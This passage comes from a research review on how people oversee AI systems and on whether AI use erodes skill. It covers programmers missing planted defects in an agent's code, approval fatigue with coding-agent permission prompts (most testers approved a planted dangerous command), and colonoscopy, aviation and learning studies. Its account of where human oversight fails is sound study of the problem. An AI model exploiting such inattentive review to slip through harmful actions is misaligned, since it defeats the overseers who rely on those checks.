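In 29 of the 43 cases, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Some left the thinking about testing to the agent as well. One asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but otherwise they only appear to be verifying the work.

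Two of the four mechanisms explain little of this. The agent's code was faulty in two thirds of the tasks, so errors weren't rare. The participants were also working actively on short tasks, unlike the people who watched Mackworth's dial. Automation bias fits better, because many participants took a passed check as evidence that the whole program was right. The table also suggests a simpler difficulty: a person has to think of an error before they can test for it, so more attention won't help someone who keeps rerunning the same example.

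Participants had some sense of how hard they had looked. Sixteen resolved one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, out of five, on the one they resolved. Their confidence was nearly the same on both. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but the longer time includes fixing the defect, so it doesn't show that looking longer would have revealed more. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Smart glasses and a watch recorded eye movements and heart activity, but neither measure reliably predicted that someone would miss an error.

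When a silent defect came in the task right after a blatant one, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful, and that one success may be enough to undo the effect.

That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, as Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge. Only six people contributed to the group with an intervening task, and the tasks differed enormously in difficulty. Most of the contrast comes from that group's unusually low success rate of 9%, which one more success would have doubled. When the silent defect came before the blatant one in the same round, participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects. If a warning simply wore off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling so far below it. The published counts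 also disagree slightly, since 12 and 1 make 13 of 35, or 37%, while the paper gives 40% for all silent defects that followed a visible failure.

After seeing how their first three solutions had really performed, participants resolved 18 of 35 silent defects in the second half of the experiment, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They chose better tests and recognised more of the defects that the tests exposed, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice and some from suspicion, since one participant said he had begun to expect a trap.

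More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at catching an agent's mistakes than people who seldom did.

This helps to reconcile the findings on expertise. Knowing the work gives people ideas about what might be wrong, which would explain why the advanced programmers and the most experienced radiologists did better. But it doesn't make them check, which would explain why Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters did worse with a better system. Familiarity with the tool seems to add little, and it did harm in the older monitoring experiments. Someone hiring a supervisor for AI agents should therefore care more about whether the candidate can do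 the work than about how many agents the candidate has used.

These results don't show how often people miss errors in ordinary work. The researchers planted the defects, and success ranged from 8% on the timetable task to 75% on the billing task, so the average depends on which defects they chose. One participant also said the tasks felt low-stakes and he would have checked more if they had mattered.

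### Approval fatigue

An agent may also ask for permission while it works, for instance before it runs a command or deletes a file. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The conditions resemble those of the 1993 flight simulation because the requests arrive while the user is trying to do something else. Harmful requests are also rare, so the low-prevalence effect applies too.

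Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The company also reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips requests.

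An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless. The contrast with plans isn't conclusive either, since people can reject a plan just because they prefer another. But it does suggest that the same users engage more when they have an opinion about what they are reviewing. An engineer usually has a view on how to repair the export button but may have none on the twentieth command that searches a folder.

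Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

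The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main explanation for the overall result, because testers who had seen few requests already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have learned from other software to click through such requests, not understood the command, or not cared about a test environment that wasn't theirs. Anthropic didn't separate these possibilities. It published the figures to argue for replacing most permission requests with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. Still, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful if anything. A company that counts each approval as human oversight probably has much less oversight than it thinks.

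### Choosing not to check

Checking a reliable machine less often can be sensible. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, two human-factors researchers, objected that experimenters often call people complacent just for missing a failure. Someone who looks at a very reliable instrument once an hour may be looking as often as she should and still miss a failure that lasts ten minutes. To show complacency, a researcher has to say how often the person should have looked, which depends on how much harm errors do and how much effort checking takes.

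Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and several described choosing not to check some of its work closely. One checked high-priority work but used other output more readily. Another knew that he wasn't reviewing what his coding agent did and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had been paying too little attention. One said that when she was very busy she might not realise how little she was thinking. Another had relied on an AI system until it cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it".

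Someone who chooses to skip a check can look the same as someone who checks too little without realising it, since both approve the work after a short look. Their confidence helps to tell them apart, because a person who chose to skip a check should know what she skipped and be less sure of the result. By that standard, most of the failures in the programming experiment weren't sensible choices to save effort. The participant who found the tasks low-stakes may have saved effort on purpose, but people who rated themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 on meeting every requirement weren't reporting a risk they had chosen to take.

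*The impact of generative AI on critical thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 2025), the best-known survey on the subject, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. These answers could have come from workers who had stopped noticing the AI's mistakes, or from workers who trusted it with tasks it does well and thought less about those. Many readers took the survey as proof that AI makes people careless, but it can't show how many respondents were in each group because nobody checked the outputs.

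People can also lapse without making a new decision, by sticking with a choice that was sensible when they made it. One of the interviewees checked a system's work closely at first, saw that it was doing well and then let it work on its own. That was reasonable for the tasks he had checked, but it stops being reasonable when the tasks become harder or the stakes rise, and he would have to notice the change himself. He may miss it if he relies on shortcuts to judge the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent prose or the presence of citations as signs that an answer was accurate, but an AI system can produce both just as easily when it is wrong. Users can see that a blatant defect needs another look, but they may not learn of a silent one until, for example, a customer complains that she never got her refund.

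## Do experienced professionals lose skill when AI does part of the task?

A radiologist who follows an AI's wrong suggestion has made a mistake, but she may still read mammograms on her own as well as she ever did. Testing whether she has lost skill requires comparing her results without the AI to her results from before she started using it.

A fall in her unaided performance would be evidence of deskilling, but it could have other causes. She may now be seeing different patients, with less to find. She may be as skilled as before but trying less hard, because she is rushed or has got used to help. Results over a few hundred cases also vary by chance. A test of Bainbridge's claim that unused skill decays has to account for all three.

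Much of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that across 44 randomised trials, the detection rate was 44.7% with this help and 36.7% without it.

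### Four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how examinations done without AI changed once doctors had started using it. Four centres in Poland installed the same AI system at the end of 2021, and from then on it switched on or off automatically according to the date. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those done in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

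The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be fairly small or very large. If the true rate had not changed, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

A more serious possibility is that the patients differed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Patients examined without AI in the second period had a median age three years lower than those in the first, and doctors found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60, compared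 with 35.6% of older patients.

Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group also included more men and more sedated patients. Both differences would normally raise detection, they argue, which makes the fall more striking. This argument is only partly convincing, because sedation made no clear difference in their own data and the argument leaves out age. Their statistical adjustment for sex and age group is better evidence, since it barely changed the result. But it divided patients only into those under 60 and the rest, and the reason for the examination was missing in more than a third of cases. Zhou thinks some difference between the groups probably remains. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

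At the same centres, doctors found an average of 1.91 adenomas in patients with at least one before the centres introduced AI, and 1.92 afterwards. If doctors had simply begun to miss more adenomas, this average should have dropped a little too, because they would also have missed some in patients who had several. The unchanged average fits better with fewer of the later patients having adenomas at all, although the samples are too small to be sure.

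Doctors also found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues read this as a sign that AI was making up for part of a real loss of skill. That is possible, but a change in the patients or the workload would also lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the unaided group have often been using it too. Zhou adds that judging this suggestion requires checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

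A comparison with centres that never installed AI would have helped to separate these explanations. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of US veterans' hospitals that included such a comparison. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals that got the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that didn't. However, the report gives no separate figures for how the doctors with the devices performed without AI.

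The Polish decline was also uneven. At the centre with the highest starting rate, detection fell from 39.7% to about 28%, while at the centre with the lowest it fell from 21.7% to about 21%. Among the endoscopists, the five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it less easily explains why the average fell, unless the whole group happened to have an unusually good autumn.

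The doctors did not appear to miss more of the dangerous growths. They found the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and found cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but the study is only weak evidence that AI made these doctors worse at finding cancer.

### Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that was planned in advance and followed each doctor before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori, the second author, also worked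 on the Polish study.

The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI was introduced and in 27.2% after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 would mean no change. They conclude that they observed no deskilling, and many readers will think this refutes the Polish result.

The interval is too wide to support that reading. A detection rate of 28.3% is equivalent to odds of 0.395 (28.3 to 71.7). Multiplying these by 0.76, the lower end of the interval, gives odds of 0.300, or a rate of about 23.1%. The Norwegian data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points, almost as large as the one in Poland, to a rise of a little over 2 points. For the less experienced group, the odds ratio was 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34, which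 is also compatible with a fall of about 5 points.

On the same scale, the Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a true odds ratio of 0.8 would be consistent with both studies. At that ratio, AI would lower the detection rate of experienced doctors who started at 28% to about 24%. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that two studies of the same true effect would differ this much by chance about 7% of the time.

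The Polish study also counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study counted only polyps that the endoscopist estimated, against an instrument, to be 5 mm or more. AI helps mostly with small growths, so a doctor who depends on it may well overlook small ones first, and the Norwegian rate would not reflect that. Since the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, the two studies may not disagree about larger growths.

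The timing also differed. In Poland the AI was on some days and off others, so a doctor might work without it the day after relying on it. In Norway nobody used it in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. But they had no unaided examinations from the middle phase, so they can't say whether doctors lost any skill.

Another reason the experienced Norwegians might not have lost skill is that they may have relied little on the AI. It didn't measurably improve their detection rate, which was 26.7% while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some were reluctant to use it, and report that some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to the AI delegate little to it, so there is no reason to expect them to get worse when it is removed.

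### Three years in a Japanese hospital

In a third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half of the endoscopy rooms at their hospital in Japan and tracked adenoma detection from 2021 to 2023. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The study covered 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. In those rooms, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced kept improving, and the other doctors' detection rates changed little.

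This is the best evidence that a doctor can use AI for years and still do well without it. But it comes from a single hospital, and the otherwise enthusiastic editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that some of the researchers had developed the system. (The editorial also misreports the Polish study, saying that the fall was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.) Pedersen and colleagues also point out that doctors learn a good deal in three years, so ordinary improvement could hide a loss of skill.

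A February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection...*, points to supplementary data in which doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas than those using it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, the unaided doctors look good partly because the comparison group was worse at finding the most serious growths. Differences between the two groups of patients would explain the result at least as well, since an invasive cancer is hard to overlook even when AI is marking other growths. Matching was supposed to prevent such differences, but it can only balance the characteristics that the researchers recorded.

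| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less so | 53, no novices |
| Detection means finding | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more | An adenoma of any size |
| Order | Before AI, then AI on some days | Before, during, after | AI in half the rooms for three years |
| AI still in use between unaided examinations? | Yes | No | Yes |
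| Unaided detection | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% (experienced) | No decline over time |

The Japanese doctors, like the Polish ones, alternated between working with AI and without it. Their results are therefore evidence against the idea that alternating is itself harmful, which could otherwise explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ.

### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if the Polish fall was real and had nothing to do with the patients, it might not be a loss of skill. After the first 100 examinations at each centre, the average endoscopist in the study did about 39 examinations with AI and 34 without it. These endoscopists had decades of practice and still worked unaided nearly half the time. It seems unlikely that a few dozen assisted examinations could wipe out such an ability in three months. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists each did about 180 examinations with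 AI and showed no clear loss afterwards.

The Polish doctors seem much more likely to have become less careful than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that AI makes clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That describes effort more than skill, although the paper's title refers to deskilling. They also cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they merely expected AI support, which could make them look less carefully but couldn't make them forget what a tumour looks like.

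Another hint comes from an experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was helping. In a letter responding to the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov interpret this as doctors waiting for the AI's markings when they should be searching. If the habit persisted without AI, doctors would be waiting for markings that never appear. Nobody has shown that it persists, because the experiment recorded only what people did while they had AI's help.

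Rushed examinations could also explain the drop in detection. The centres handled far more patients after AI arrived, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. Those times might have been more informative than the adjustments for age and sex.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the bowel folds that can conceal growths. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when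 the tool is unavailable or wrong. The idea is sensible, but the Polish study offers little support for it, because no other measured result improved while adenoma detection fell.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also describe the effect as a reduction in detection "once AI was withdrawn", which is a little misleading, since the centres never withdrew it.

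Doctors who miss adenomas after a period of working with AI may have lost skill, or they may be making less effort. The patient is harmed either way, but a hospital could restore effort by changing the workload or checking results, whereas doctors would have to relearn a lost skill. Researchers could distinguish the two by showing doctors the same recorded examinations before and after a period with AI, some under ordinary conditions and some with a strong incentive to do well. Doctors who perform normally when given the incentive haven't lost the skill. Using the same recordings for everyone would also prevent differences between patients from affecting the comparison.

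### What pilots forget

Aviation researchers have long run similar tests, because they have simulators. A pilot in a simulator knows someone is grading her, so she is presumably trying, and a poor result is better evidence of what she can do.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded the flying, and asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. Most pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand had held up well, even among those who said they rarely practised.

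The pilots made more frequent and more serious mistakes when they had to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display, decide which navigation step came next or recognise a failed instrument than they did in handling the controls. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that people may keep some skills by following along mentally while a machine does the work, although weaker pilots might simply be more prone to daydreaming.

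The abilities that were weak in Casner's pilots, such as working out where they were and what to do next, are mainly what lawyers and engineers delegate to AI. These pilots therefore give a better idea of what AI might do to professionals than the usual image of a pilot who has forgotten how to land. A lawyer who spends two years correcting AI drafts may get slower at seeing which clauses a deal needs. That is a guess based on another profession, and sixteen pilots are a small sample. Casner and colleagues also tested them only once, so the study can't show whether every weak ability had once been strong.

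A larger study suggests that hand-flying suffers too. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator and measured how far they strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

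These results are consistent if a pilot can become less precise and still fly acceptably. The Polish researchers cite the second study when they say that automation erodes flying skill, but this is misleading because long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and so get few landings of any kind. The autopilot is only one reason they are out of practice, and we can't tell from the study how much it contributes.

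Research on other skills supports the distinction between doing and thinking. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Winfred Arthur and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles about people who had stopped using something they had learned. They lost physical skills more slowly than cognitive ones. Performance had barely fallen right after training, but after more than a year without practice it had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations, a large decline. Most professionals who use AI should lose less, because they haven't stopped practising completely and have usually practised for much longer than the participants in a training experiment.

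### Other professions, and what people fear

Comparable measurements for lawyers, programmers and radiologists are hard to find. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and specifically allowed for studies of how well people work without AI after being exposed to it. Of the nine studies behind his main findings, only the Polish one measured this. He worked alone and selected the studies by judgement, so there may be others, but radiology at least has no well-known equivalent despite its long experience with AI. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment could see the suggestions as they worked, so their errors do not show that they had lost skill.

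Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* claims in its opening lines that studies show AI degrading the abilities of physicians and software engineers. But the software study it describes tested what engineers learned from a new task, not whether they lost skills they already had.

The same article gives a more relevant example. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied a group of accountants who had used an automated system, though not an AI one, for more than ten years. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This looks much more like lost skill than anything in the colonoscopy studies, because someone who can't remember the steps won't recover them by concentrating. The accountants had also gone much longer without practice than the Polish endoscopists, who had barely stopped. But the case has no measurement from before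 the system arrived, and we can't tell from one group how common this is.

There are more surveys about skill loss than tests of it. Scientific American reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) surveyed 118 specialists who use instruments to examine and treat the lungs, and 73% were concerned that routine use of AI would erode their procedural skill. Nearly nine in ten of the specialists also thought AI had great clinical potential, so the concern was not limited to people who disliked AI.

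Most of these lung specialists worked in places where AI was rare in their field, so they can't have been reporting its effects on their own skill. Marchi and Corbetta say they measured perceptions rather than competence. The answers may partly reflect publicity around the Polish study, which Marchi and Corbetta call the most instructive evidence available. They also wrongly describe that study as prospective, when its researchers had analyzed old records.

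Even people who have used AI for years may not notice that they have lost skill. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI assistance could hide the loss from them because the assisted results stay good. The accountants would presumably have told a survey that they knew their jobs. Fear of losing skill is a reasonable motive for testing people, and it may affect whether they accept a new system, but a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors have got worse will have to look at how they perform without AI.

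### Getting a skill back

Very little is known about whether professionals regain lost skill. Of the three colonoscopy studies, only the Norwegian one followed doctors after AI was permanently removed, and it found no clear loss of skill, so it could not show whether lost skill returns. The results from long-haul pilots are mildly encouraging, because if recent practice matters more than total experience, pilots who start practising again should improve. But Haslbeck and Hoermann compared different pilots and did not retrain any of them.

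Recovery time should depend on what went wrong. An endoscopist who had only stopped looking carefully might recover within days, or as soon as someone started checking her results. A pilot who has lost the skill of working out her position without a map probably needs to practise that specifically, and more hand-flying might not help much. An accountant who has forgotten a procedure can look it up if it is documented. People generally relearn things faster than they first learned them, but nobody seems to have measured how much faster this is for professionals who have worked with AI.

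The Norwegian researchers, Pedersen and colleagues, suggest that the drop in detection seen in Poland may fade, and they may already have the data for a first test. Five of their six experienced doctors each did more than 100 unaided examinations after the AI was removed. If the drop does fade, detection should have been lowest in the first weeks of that phase and then risen. With only six experienced doctors, the dip would have to be large to be noticeable.

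## Do beginners still learn the work if AI does it for them?

An experienced engineer who delegates a junior task like fixing the broken export button skips a kind of repair she has done many times. A beginner might have used the same repair to learn how to trace a fault through unfamiliar code, and may never learn this if an agent does the work. Comparing the beginner with her past self wouldn't reveal this, because she never had the skill to lose. Researchers have to compare beginners who delegate the work with similar beginners who do it by hand, and test both groups without AI.

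### Why good practice can teach little

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does a task at the time, from learning, which is a lasting change in what they can do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the distinction classical and cites a 2015 review by Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork. Performance and learning can diverge even when no AI is involved. Pupils who solve twenty problems of the same type in a row usually do well that day, but a week later they often do worse than pupils who practised a mixture and made more mistakes. Mixed practice makes pupils work out which method each problem needs, which the later test also requires.

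AI can widen the gap, because it can supply the part of the work that would have taught the learner something. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, puts this into a small model. A learner's unaided skill is z = L(e, a), where e is the effort she puts into practice and a is how much she uses AI. The model makes three assumptions:

- More effort builds more skill.
- AI raises the amount of skill that each unit of effort builds.
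- With no effort, AI builds no skill at all, so L(0, a) = 0.

On these assumptions, two learners can use AI equally heavily and hand in equally good work, while one learns faster than she would have alone and the other learns nothing. AI can also reduce learning by making effort easier to avoid.

Beginners often learn a lot from a finished solution, but they have to study it rather than paste it and move on. Studying counts as effort in Yao's sense, so the third assumption is not as strong as it sounds.

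### Fifty-two engineers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, according to a summary by Anthropic, which presents the study as its own research. None of the engineers knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once.

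After a warm-up, participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, using starter code and a short explanation of the concepts. A randomly chosen group also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mostly on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

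The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, 17 percentage points below the 67% averaged by the group that coded by hand. That is about a quarter lower, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". The effect size was 0.738 standard deviations, so the average AI user did worse than roughly three quarters of the people who coded by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

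The largest gap was on the debugging questions. Participants without AI made more mistakes, including some about Trio's concepts, and had to fix them. Anthropic thinks this is probably how they learned to debug. They would need the same skill to catch an agent's silent defects.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did with the assistant.

| What participants did with the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
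|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people with no AI. Those who asked only conceptual questions finished in 22 minutes, so learning the library apparently added little time.

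Anthropic says this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause, so it can't show that asking for explanations protects learning. The groups were tiny, and the participants chose their own approach. An engineer who already half understands a concept can ask a good question about it, while one who is lost may have little choice but to paste in an error message and ask for a fix. This could explain why the people who kept asking the AI to debug were the slowest and scored lowest.

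The main comparison is more reliable because the assistant was randomly assigned. But it covers only one library and a quiz taken minutes after the task. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a longer experiment, in which Jošt and colleagues followed 32 undergraduates for ten weeks as they learned React, a toolkit for building web pages. Students who relied more on AI acquired less skill, but here too, they may have turned to AI because they were struggling.

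### Answers, hints and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online, 1,058 of whom were included in the analysis. In the first trial, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

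People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11%. But the trial was flawed because Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a weak participant could reach three by copying from the AI. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left the unaided group with fewer weak participants.

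The second trial fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the others 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the third trial, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of the questions correctly and the others 89%, and the AI group skipped more questions.

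In the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same share as people who never had AI.

The remaining participants give reason to doubt this apparently strong support for hints. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the unaided group. They can't have learned from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, or just lucky. The people who asked for hints may likewise have differed from those who asked for answers. The groups had similar scores on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems, so it could have missed real differences between them.

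These trials are also better evidence about effort than about learning. Most participants had presumably studied fractions at school, and the whole session took about 15 minutes. Those who copied answers missed a warm-up that the others got, and people paid a flat rate have good reason to skip a problem once it feels tedious. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that unaided work feels harder. This would matter a great deal to beginners if it lasts, because they spend much of their time stuck, but the trials didn't test anyone the next day.

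Bastani, Bastani and colleagues avoided self-selection by varying the tool in a high-school mathematics trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which a scientific journal published in 2025. The trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version set up to give hints without revealing the answer, and some with no AI.

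KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the students without AI:

| Practised with | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No different |

An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), suggests that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The hint-giving version prevented the harm, but students who used it learned no more than those who practised without it, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. Students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they were learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

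### Years of practice

Yao tried to follow practice over a much longer period, using data on 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where anyone can practise programming problems and enter contests for a chess-style rating. Some of these users also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for individual school pupils. Both finals are supervised and held without AI.

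Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from behaviour. A person who pastes in AI-written code should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per solved problem, and make fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into a score and compared it with changes in people's ratings.

Among users who weren't on either competition's lists of finalists, those with a score one standard deviation higher after the release of ChatGPT gained about 18 fewer rating points, against an average gain of about 300. Yao found no clear relationship among users who were on the lists. Among collegiate finalists who had started competing after June 2021, when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared, those who shifted more towards AI-like practice had slightly better team results, with about 0.16 more problems solved against an average of 4.8.

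Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds remove people who let AI replace their practice. The finalists who practise in an AI-like way would then be mostly people who still put in the effort and use AI to get more out of it. This fits the model well, but much of the evidence is fragile:

- Practice habits didn't change sharply when Copilot or ChatGPT came out, and the gap between recent and older entrants was widest on hard problems, where AI was least likely to help. The score may partly measure something other than AI use.
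- The result about recent finalists rests on 67 people, some of whom shared a team score.
- Users who moved further towards AI-like practice over time didn't gain less rating in the open group, although replacing practice with AI ought to have hurt at least some of them.

Yao reports all of this and doesn't claim to show causation. The study still makes a convincing point about hiring. An employer who sees only a record of solved problems can't tell whether the candidate learned anything from solving them, but an exam without AI can at least show what she can do alone.

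### Workers who improved and kept the gains

The best evidence on the other side is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a business-software firm and its subcontractors. An AI system followed their text chats with customers and suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the system resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the newest and least skilled improved most. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 resolved problems per hour after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months.

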